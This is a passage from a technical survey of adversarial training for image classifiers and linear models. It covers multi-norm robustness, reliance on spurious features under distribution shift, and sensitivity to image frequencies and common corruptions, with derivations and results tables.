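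For such a network, the input gradient plays the role of w, as in the earlier approximation for deep networks. Yan and colleagues prove that an image is safe from attacks in several norms if its margin exceeds the largest of a set of terms, one for each norm. These terms use upper bounds on the network's sensitivity, so an image can be safe without meeting the condition.

Testing robustness against a single norm is still misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. On average, their worst-case accuracy across several norms was 23.5 percentage points lower than their accuracy under L-infinity attacks. Models trained against L-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

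Newer training methods have improved only modestly on Tramèr and Boneh's. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty that reduces correlations among a network's weights. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network resisted L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on 59.9% of images, compared with 56.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's method. With larger L2 and L-infinity radii, the figures were 37.5% for S2O and 35.6% for Tramèr and Boneh's method.

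Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, argue that the objectives for different norms compete when a network has a single set of weights. Their network therefore has separate sets of weights, called experts, in some layers and chooses one for each input. It resisted all three kinds of attack on 18.2% of images in CIFAR-100 and 39.7% in ImageNet-100, about two percentage points more than the best competing method on both. An attacker can also try to make the network choose the wrong expert, so Zhang and Wang exclude experts that are too weak against attacks in any one norm. Separate experts could not help on the distribution with one strong feature, because Theorem 1 covers every classifier, including one that chooses among experts.

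## Core and spurious features under distribution shift

Adversarial training can make a linear model more vulnerable to distribution shifts that no adversary chose. A distribution shift is a difference between training and test data. Suppose a classifier learns to recognize water birds from photographs that nearly all show water in the background. The bird is a core feature, and the background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label but adds no information about it once the core features are known. If new photographs show the birds on land, the correlation no longer holds and the classifier may fail.

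Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, and that the size of the effect depends on the norm of the attack.

### The loss with unlimited Gaussian data

Let the features be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and let y = w\*·x plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The true weights w\* are zero on all spurious features. A model with weights w has the prediction error

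y - w·x = (w\* - w)·x + noise.

This is a sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance

R = (w - w\*)·Σ(w - w\*) + σ².

The adversary adds ε‖w‖∗ to the absolute error, which has mean √(2/π)·√R. Squaring the sum and averaging gives

R + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖∗√R + ε²‖w‖∗²,

the formula that Dohmatob and Scetbon also use. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, had derived it for L2 attacks. Moayeri and colleagues extend it to every Lp norm.

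The loss depends on w only through the dual norm and √R, the standard deviation of the prediction error, and it increases with both. So the minimizer has the smallest prediction error of all weights whose dual norm is no larger than its own. Ridge regression and the lasso, which match adversarial training in large Gaussian samples, would therefore rely on spurious features in the same way. The effect comes from shrinking the weights, which both adversarial training and explicit penalties do.

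### Why spurious features receive weight

The true weights minimize R, so a small move away from them that shortens w barely increases R but reduces the dual norm by much more. When the targets contain noise, any positive radius therefore shrinks the weights on the core features. This leaves part of the core signal in the residuals, and a spurious feature can help predict that part only if the two are correlated. Javanmard and colleagues show that when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the minimizer under L2 attacks is a smaller multiple of w\*.

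Whether the spurious feature is worth using depends on how much its weight adds to the dual norm:

- Under L1 attacks, a spurious feature costs nothing until its absolute weight matches the largest one.
- Under L2 attacks, the first bit of weight is almost free, as it is under the Frobenius bound in robust regression.
- Under L-infinity attacks, each unit of weight costs the same on every feature, so the model prefers whichever feature has the larger covariance with the residuals.

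This example has one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The target equals the core feature, so the true weights are (1, 0), with norm 1 in all three norms. The table shows the best weights when the attack is strong enough to halve the dual norm, which takes a radius between 0.87 and 1. The last two columns give R with the original correlation and after a shift that removes it. In the last row, the spurious feature is four times as large.

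| Attack in training | Core weight | Spurious weight | Share of squared weight on the spurious feature | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| L2 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 7% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| L-infinity | 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L-infinity, spurious feature × 4 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Of the models in the first three rows, the one that relies most on the spurious feature has the lowest error before the shift and the highest after it. The spurious feature also helps against the attack. With an L1 radius of 0.87, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.67 with both features and 0.74 with the core feature alone.

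### The five-feature experiment

Moayeri and colleagues computed the minimizer for two core and three spurious features, all with variance 1. The target is the sum of the core features plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. A parameter η controls the correlations. Each spurious feature correlates with each core feature at about 0.32 when η is 0.25, and at about 0.55 when η is 0.5. They measured reliance on the spurious features by those features' share of the squared weights.

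Under L1 and L2 attacks, this share grew with the radius. With L1 attacks, it levelled off at 3/5, the fraction of features that are spurious, because a strong penalty on the largest weight makes all the weights equal. It also levelled off at the spurious fraction in experiments with four and ten core features and varying numbers of spurious ones. With L2 attacks, each weight becomes proportional to its feature's covariance with the target as the weights approach zero, which implies a limit of about 36% for the share at η = 0.5.

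Models trained with L-infinity perturbations did not use the spurious features until the experimenters multiplied those features by a large enough factor k. Multiplying a feature by k also multiplies its covariance with the residuals by k, but leaves the penalty per unit of weight unchanged. In this design, the spurious features overtake the core features when k exceeds about 1.64 for η = 0.5, or 2.85 for η = 0.25. Above the threshold, reliance on the spurious features grew with both k and ε.

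The share of squared weight understates this reliance, because a larger feature needs less weight to have the same influence. In the last row of the table above, the spurious feature has only 0.7% of the squared weight. Measured in the feature's original units, its weight is 0.15, and its share is 10%.

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that L-infinity training increases reliance on spurious features only if those features have a larger scale than the core features. This is too strong as a general rule, because L-infinity training can favor a spurious feature that summarizes several core features even if its scale is no larger. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent core features with variance 1, and a spurious feature equals (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which also has variance 1. A weight of √2 on the spurious feature alone predicts the target perfectly. The L1 norm of these weights is 1.41, compared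 with 2 for the true weights, so L-infinity training uses only the spurious feature.

### Units and feature-specific radii

The scale result and the zero-weight condition both mean that the outcome of training with a single radius depends on the features' units. If we record a length in centimetres instead of metres, an attack with the same radius can change that length by only a hundredth as much, so the model can rely on it more safely.

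Separate radii solve this problem. Let τⱼ be a positive scale for feature j, and require the vector with entries δⱼ/τⱼ to have Lp norm at most ε. The penalty then uses the dual norm of the vector with entries τⱼwⱼ instead of w. For L-infinity attacks, it is a weighted sum like the one for separate error bounds in robust regression:

ε Σⱼ τⱼ|wⱼ|.

If τⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j, changing the feature's units multiplies τⱼ and divides wⱼ by the same factor, so the penalty stays the same. In the two-feature example, setting τⱼ this way cancels the factor of four and brings the spurious weight back to zero.

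Standard deviations are not always the right scales. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that the fitted weights of features that are either 0 or 1 depend on the proportion of ones. Dividing each feature by its variance reduces this effect for the lasso, while ridge regression requires dividing by the standard deviation. The correction makes the estimated weights more variable. For the lasso, it corresponds to L-infinity radii proportional to the variances, so a feature that equals 1 in half of the examples would have a radius about 25 times that of a feature that equals 1 in 1% of them.

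Knowledge of the attacker can also determine the radii. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) does not perturb features that an attacker cannot change, and one of its schemes gives larger radii to features that correlate more strongly with the target. In its tests against realistic attacks, networks trained with non-uniform L2 perturbations resisted more attacks than networks trained with uniform ones. When some features are spurious, however, radii that grow with correlation penalize the core features most. In the two-feature example with L-infinity attacks, such radii bring the spurious feature exactly to the point where the model could start using it.

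### Breaking the correlation

To measure the harm of relying on spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues trained one model on the two core features alone and another on all five, with η = 0.25. They generated each feature as a combination of five independent Gaussian variables. For the shifted data, they added random noise with variance v to the coefficients of the spurious features. The spurious features had the same scale as the core features for L1 and L2 training, and three times that scale for L-infinity training, just above the threshold of 2.85.

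Without a shift, either model could have the lower error, depending on the radius. As the shift grew, error consistently rose more for the model with all five features. The setup guarantees this on average, because the random coefficients raise the expected squared error by 5v times the sum of the squared spurious weights, which is zero for the model that uses only core features. The experiment therefore illustrates how much a given reliance on spurious features can increase error, while the evidence that adversarial training creates this reliance comes from the earlier experiments.

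### Twenty image models

Moayeri and colleagues then tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each architecture, they used one ordinary network as a baseline, five networks adversarially trained with L2 perturbations of radius 0.25 to 5, and five adversarially trained with L-infinity perturbations of radius 0.5/255 to 8/255.

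Five benchmarks separate objects from their usual surroundings in different ways:

- ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
- RIVAL10 has ten classes and marks the outline of each object, so researchers can add noise to the object or the background and compare the losses in accuracy.
- Salient ImageNet-1M allows a similar comparison of core and spurious image regions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.
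- ImageNet-9 pastes objects from nine broad classes onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes.
- Waterbirds pastes land and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images.

| Benchmark | Measure | L2 training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy | Lower than baseline | Lower than baseline |
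| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to the object relative to the background | Reduced | Reduced |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Sensitivity to core relative to spurious regions | Reduced | No consistent reduction |
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost with backgrounds from random classes | Larger loss in 9 of 10 networks | Larger loss in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when the background does not match | Larger loss in 10 of 10 networks | Larger loss in 6 of 10 |

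On ImageNet-9, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, and the ResNet-50 trained with an L2 radius of 5 lost 18.9%. L2 training had a stronger effect than L-infinity training, as the linear theory predicts. The comparison between norms is reasonably fair because networks with corresponding radii had similar ImageNet accuracy. With the largest radii, the ResNet-50s scored 56.1% (L2) and 54.5% (L-infinity).

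Both figures are far below the ordinary network's 75.8%, which complicates the comparison with the baseline. Moayeri and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy. The same ratio stayed roughly constant on ImageNet-C, which blurs or otherwise corrupts whole images without separating objects from their backgrounds. The contrast suggests that broken correlations matter, but the division fully adjusts for lower ImageNet accuracy only if the two accuracies are proportional. If every network scored 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, the ratio would fall from 0.47 to 0.29 as ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, even if reliance on backgrounds stayed the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models in *OODRobustBench* and found that performance on ordinary and shifted data often follows a straight line, which need not pass through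 zero. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so it does not isolate the effect of backgrounds. The ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results are more direct evidence.

Spurious features also made networks more robust as long as the correlation held. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were mostly red and the other five mostly green, and trained networks on them without attacks. A stronger correlation between colour and class raised accuracy on unattacked test images with the same tints, and raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. This agrees with the linear example, where the spurious feature lowers the worst-case loss, and contradicts the view that relying on spurious features always makes a model more vulnerable to attack.

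### Where the linear theory falls short

The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is roughly true of objects and backgrounds, but not of an object's shape and colour. The theory also describes the loss with unlimited data, so it leaves out whatever a model learns from chance patterns in the training set.

Moayeri and colleagues' account of L-infinity training is the least complete. They suggest that the effect is absent on Salient ImageNet-1M because spurious features have a smaller scale when there are 1,000 classes, so a smaller change could make one class's background resemble another's. They did not measure these scales. In a wider version of ResNet-50, L-infinity training sometimes reduced the accuracy lost with random backgrounds. They say lower overall accuracy may be one reason, but note that their theory does not explain a real reduction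 in reliance on spurious features.

In the theory, adversarial training cannot reduce reliance on spurious features because ordinary training already gives them zero weight. Real networks, however, often depend on backgrounds before any adversarial training. If the core features are noisy or hard to detect, a spurious feature carries extra information and receives weight even in ordinary training. L-infinity training can then shrink or remove that weight, as it does with other weak features.

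In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyze such a case with a linear classifier that takes two noisy features as input. The mean of the core feature always has the sign of the label, while the mean of the spurious feature agrees with the label in only a share ζ of the examples. They train a first classifier on clean data, perturb the data to fool it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test both on data where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

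L2 perturbations did not reliably improve accuracy on the shifted data and often reduced it. L-infinity perturbations improved accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious feature did. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, both kinds of perturbation could reduce accuracy.

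For example, suppose both features have variance 1 and means of size 1, and ζ is 0.75. The core feature then points toward the correct label with an average strength of 1, and the spurious feature with 0.5. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.1 lowers both strengths by 0.1, which is 10% of the core feature's strength and 20% of the spurious feature's. An L2 perturbation is proportional to the weights, and the first classifier gives the spurious feature only about 0.28 times the weight of the core feature. With a comparable radius of 0.14, the core feature loses 14% of its strength and the spurious feature 8%, which favors a shift toward the spurious feature in the second classifier.

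These results limit the claim about L-infinity training and support the one about L2 training. The theoretical comparison uses a small radius of 0.01, and the experiments use synthetic data with two features. Perturbing the data at every training step, as adversarial training normally does, gave similar results.

### Other evidence from image classifiers

Later image studies mostly examine related questions. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) studies training methods that also use inverse adversarial examples, which are inputs perturbed to make the network more confident in the correct label. It finds that the extra confidence comes partly from the background. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the image regions that influence a network overlap with the background.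 As the inverse perturbations grew stronger, this overlap rose much more in a network trained with inverse examples than in one trained with ordinary adversarial examples. The choice of perturbation therefore affects reliance on backgrounds, but this experiment does not compare ordinary adversarial training with training on clean images.

Luo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from 50 images in each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell substantially in many classes, but barely changed or even rose in others. Removing the background's influence altogether can therefore make a classifier worse.

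Some findings point the opposite way from those of Moayeri and colleagues. According to *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), several studies found that adversarial training can make networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which many researchers regard as a spurious feature. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) discusses images of a handwritten digit above or below a meaningless block. Adversarially trained networks respond to the block less than ordinary networks do. This is consistent with the linear theory, because the block is uncorrelated with the digit and so cannot replace any of the lost signal. The texture result is harder to reconcile with a general claim that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, although fine texture may be easier for an attacker to alter than a whole background.

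The training data may matter more than the training method. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object it usually accompanies. All networks trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet were heavily influenced by these features. Features found with an adversarially trained network also misled other networks, which suggests that the correlations in the data are the main cause. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites separate work that ranked ImageNet images by their spurious cues and reached the same conclusion.

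## Image frequencies: which directions stay sensitive

Weather, cameras and file compression change images, but these changes aren't chosen to cause errors. A change v shifts the output of a linear model with weights w by w·v. The dual norm of w limits how large w·v can be for any v of a given size, but it doesn't determine w·v for a particular v. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the shift (0.6, 0.8) raises the output by 1, while the equally long shift (0.8, -0.6) leaves it unchanged. To predict how adversarial training affects the response to noise or fog, we need to know which directions it gives less weight.

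### Random noise

If noise adds an independent random value with mean zero and variance s² to each feature, the output changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance s²‖w‖₂². The expected squared error therefore rises by exactly s²‖w‖₂². This increase depends on the L2 norm of w, regardless of which norm limited the perturbations in training.

Random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same length. Noise with standard deviation s in each of d features has a Euclidean length of about s√d and typically shifts the output by about s‖w‖₂. An L2 attack of that length can shift the output by s√d‖w‖₂, which is √d times as much, or about 55 times as much for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values.

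Training least squares on many noisy copies of each example therefore amounts to ridge regression with a penalty of s². Bertsimas and Ma (2024), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, derive ridge regression similarly, by averaging the squared error over all the data errors in a symmetric uncertainty set. If each entry can be wrong by up to c, averaging gives a ridge penalty of c²/3. The worst case over the same errors shifts each residual by c‖w‖₁, so averaging instead replaces the L1 norm with the L2 norm. In their tests, the averaged version predicted new data better than the worst-case version.

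### How much weight each direction keeps

For Gaussian data, L2 adversarial training shrinks the weights most in the directions where the inputs vary least. To derive this, we start from the previous section's loss for unlimited data,

R + 2cε‖w‖₂√R + ε²‖w‖₂²,

where c = √(2/π) and R is the expected squared error without an attack. At a nonzero minimum with R above zero, the gradient is zero, which gives

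(1 + cε‖w‖₂/√R) Σ(w\* - w) = (ε² + cε√R/‖w‖₂) w.

The factors in brackets are positive numbers. Dividing by the one on the left gives Σ(w\* - w) = κw, with

κ = (ε² + cε√R/‖w‖₂) / (1 + cε‖w‖₂/√R).

Along a principal direction of the data, Σ simply multiplies by the variance in that direction. We call this variance λ, a letter that stood for the strength of a penalty in earlier sections. If the true weight along the direction is a\* and the trained weight is a, then λ(a\* - a) = κa, so

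a = a\* · λ/(λ + κ).

The same κ applies to every direction and acts as the ridge penalty. With κ = 1, directions with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 keep about 99%, 50% and 1% of their weight.

*Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) proves this result for noiseless targets. In that case, κ is zero up to one radius, so the true weights remain optimal, and above a larger radius all the weights are zero. Between the two radii, κ depends on the solution, so it has to be computed numerically.

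In the following example, the targets contain no noise, and the true weights make each direction contribute equally to the targets' variance.

| Variance | True weight | Weight after L2 training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.099 | 1% |

Here κ = 1 at a radius of about 0.54. An attack of this size is about 5% of the standard deviation of 10 in the first direction, but more than five times the standard deviation of 0.1 in the last one. The true weights stay optimal up to a radius of about 0.08, and all the weights are zero above about 7.3.

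Stopping ordinary training early has a similar effect. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that gradient descent with very small steps, starting from zero weights, has learned a share 1 - exp(-tλ) of each true weight after time t. At t = 1, the weights in the example's three directions are about 100%, 63% and 1% of their true values. With the best stopping time, the error under L2 attacks is at most 1.69 times the lowest possible.

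### What this predicts for images

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, called Fourier components, that each alternate between light and dark at a certain frequency. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies to fine detail. If images have the same statistics at every position and we ignore edge effects, these waves are the principal directions of the data. Natural images vary mostly at low frequencies, so λ is large for smooth patterns and small for fine ones.

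The formula therefore predicts that L2 training reduces the response to fine noise but barely changes the response to smooth shifts. In the example, the error that noise adds falls from 101s² to 0.27s², while the response to a shift along the high-variance direction falls by only 1%. The shrinkage also raises the squared error on clean data from 0 to 1.23, so the L2-trained model has the lower total error only if s² exceeds about 0.012.

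In a classifier, however, the effect of a shift depends on its size relative to the margins, which also shrink. A shift of one standard deviation along the high-variance direction moves the output by 0.58 of the output's standard deviation with the true weights, and by 0.89 after L2 training. The effect grows because the model has lost most of the signal from the other two directions. Its predictions can therefore become less robust to smooth changes even though no weight has grown.

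### Noise and fog on CIFAR-10

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested whether the frequency of a corruption explains which training methods help against it. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially.

They first added a single wave of fixed L2 length to the test images and recorded the error at each frequency. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

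They also used CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies common corruptions to the test images at five severities. The table gives accuracy averaged over the severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
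| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |

The results for noise agree well with the linear prediction. The results for smooth changes are harder to interpret because adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images by nine percentage points. Relative to each network's own clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network lost only 0.2 points from brightness changes, while the ordinary network lost 1.3. With fog, the adversarially trained network lost 14.6 points and the ordinary network lost 6.3, so lower clean accuracy cannot explain the whole difference.

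Contrast changes lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the adversarially trained network and 14 for the ordinary network, so on average adversarial training did not make contrast changes more harmful. It may make severe changes more harmful, however. Yin and colleagues cite earlier tests in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Contrast is also a poor test of the linear theory. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel toward the image's average brightness. If a linear classifier has no constant term and its weights sum to zero, lowering the contrast multiplies its output by a positive factor, so the predicted class stays the same. The errors on low-contrast images therefore depend on how the networks differ from such a model.

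Adversarial training raised average accuracy across all the corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%. But the adversarially trained network was 8% worse on another common measure, which divides its error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios. This measure gives more weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well, such as brightness changes.

### Where frequency is not enough

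Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on foggy images. Under the most severe fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network.

Even in a linear model, w·v depends on both the strength of the shift at each frequency and how its waves line up with those in the weights. Random noise lines them up differently each time, while real fog has a consistent structure. Yin and colleagues suggest another reason, that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images contain less high-frequency information.

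Training can also avoid the tradeoff between noise and fog. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions and reached 94.6% on fog.

The frequencies of the attacks give a more direct comparison with the theory. Against a linear model, the worst L2 perturbation is proportional to w, so it has the same frequencies as the weights. In the three-direction example, L2 training reduces the share of the perturbation's squared length in the low-variance direction from 99% to 4%. Yin and colleagues found a similar change in their networks, where successful attacks on the ordinary network were spread over all frequencies and those on the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low ones.

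Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient, which corresponds to w in a linear model. They find that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, architecture and training method.

Making a network rely on low frequencies does not by itself make it robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to match human brain activity. The more robust of these networks relied more on low frequencies and on a band of middle frequencies that people use to recognize objects. The study then steered other networks toward these frequencies by scrambling the rest of the spectrum in some training images. Steering toward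 low frequencies changed the networks' frequency reliance much more than training on brain data had, but it improved adversarial robustness only modestly. Steering toward the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it.

### Corruption tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements support the concern about smooth changes more consistently than the predicted benefit against noise. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested language models that receive images through a separate network, called a vision encoder. They compared the standard encoder CLIP with four adversarially trained encoders. The table shows how much image caption scores fell between the mildest and the most severe version of each corruption. It groups the corruptions by their main frequencies, as *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative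 to Neural Data for Improving Convolutional Neural Network Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does.

| Main frequencies | Corruption | Standard CLIP | Adversarially trained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Contrast | 31% | 94–96% |
| Low | Fog | 14% | 57–84% |
| Low | Brightness | 4% | 7–20% |
| Medium | Defocus blur | 27% | 46–61% |
| Medium | JPEG compression | 11% | 2–8% |
| High | Gaussian noise | 34% | 28–56% |

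All four adversarially trained encoders did much worse with fog and low contrast. They did better with JPEG compression, which mostly alters fine detail. Under Gaussian noise, the two encoders with large-scale adversarial pretraining lost slightly less than CLIP, while the two made by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP lost more. The defocus blur result goes against the linear prediction, because blur removes fine detail, which these encoders should rely on less.

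In two question-answering tests, the encoders again lost more performance than CLIP under fog and low contrast, but results under noise were mixed. The encoders also differ in architecture and training data, so adversarial training may not explain all of these differences.

*ImageNet-C* results suggest the same pattern but are harder to separate from a general loss of accuracy. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025), an ordinary network did better than an adversarially trained one on most corruptions and severities. Adversarial training worsened performance on corrupted images by 23%, but it worsened error on clean images by 54%. A gap in clean accuracy is common. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models are 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture. A fair test of frequency sensitivity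 would therefore compare how much accuracy each model loses from its own clean level.

### Pixels or frequencies

The λ/(λ + κ) formula holds only for L2 attacks, but adversarial training on images often uses L-infinity attacks, which limit the largest change to any pixel. For L1 and L-infinity attacks, the result depends on whether the limit applies to pixels or to frequencies.

Rewriting an image as a suitably scaled sum of waves rotates the coordinate system. This preserves Euclidean lengths, so an L2 budget allows the same perturbations in pixel and wave coordinates. The L1 and L-infinity norms change under rotation. For example, a weight on a single pixel is spread evenly over all frequencies, and a weight on a single wave is spread over the whole image.

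In an image with two pixels of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the smooth pattern, in which both pixels change together, has variance 1.9, and the fine pattern, in which they change in opposite directions, has variance 0.1. In this example, the true weights are (1, 0), so the target equals the first pixel. The table shows how much of the response to each pattern remains when training halves the dual norm.

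| Attack in training | Limit on pixels: smooth | Limit on pixels: fine | Limit on frequencies: smooth | Limit on frequencies: fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| L2 | 70% | 11% | 70% | 11% |
| L-infinity | 50% | 50% | 95% | 5% |

When the limit applies to pixels, L-infinity training halves the weight on the first pixel and leaves the second at zero, so the responses to both frequencies shrink equally. L1 training gives the weights (0.5, 0.45), because it penalizes only the larger weight and the second pixel can replace most of the lost signal. These weights are nearly equal, so the model barely responds to the fine pattern. When the limit applies to frequencies, the two norms swap effects. This exact swap occurs only with two pixels, but with more pixels the result still depends on which coordinates the limit applies to.

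When the perturbation limit applies to uncorrelated frequencies, L-infinity training lowers each absolute weight by an amount inversely proportional to the frequency's variance λ, stopping at zero. It can therefore remove low-variance frequencies completely. L1 training caps all absolute weights at the same level, whatever the variances. Neither rule applies when the limit is on pixels. The effect on each frequency then depends on the true weights and the correlations between pixels. The low-frequency bias of networks trained with pixel limits therefore does not follow from the L2 formula.

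Rotation doesn't change the L2 result, but the result depends on the relative scale of the directions. If we measure perturbations along each direction in units of its standard deviation, every direction keeps the same share of its weight, 1/(1 + κ). The preference for low frequencies comes from allowing equally large perturbations in directions where natural images vary by very different amounts.

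A network's architecture can also favour one set of coordinates. Faghri and colleagues study two-layer linear convolutional networks. The first layer applies a filter as long as the input at every position, wrapping around at the edges, and the second layer takes a weighted sum of the results. The network computes a linear function, but on separable data, gradient descent favours weights whose Fourier transform has a small L1 norm. Under some conditions, this makes the network as robust as possible to perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient is limited, without adversarial training.

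They used the same kind of attack on deep CIFAR-10 networks. In their examples, attacking an ordinary network with only low frequencies required a limit of 50/255 on each coefficient, compared with 8/255 for high frequencies. Yin and colleagues also found that ordinary networks are robust to low-frequency perturbations. When the attack could use all frequencies with a limit of 20/255, accuracy fell almost to zero for every network tested, including those trained adversarially against L2 or L-infinity pixel perturbations.
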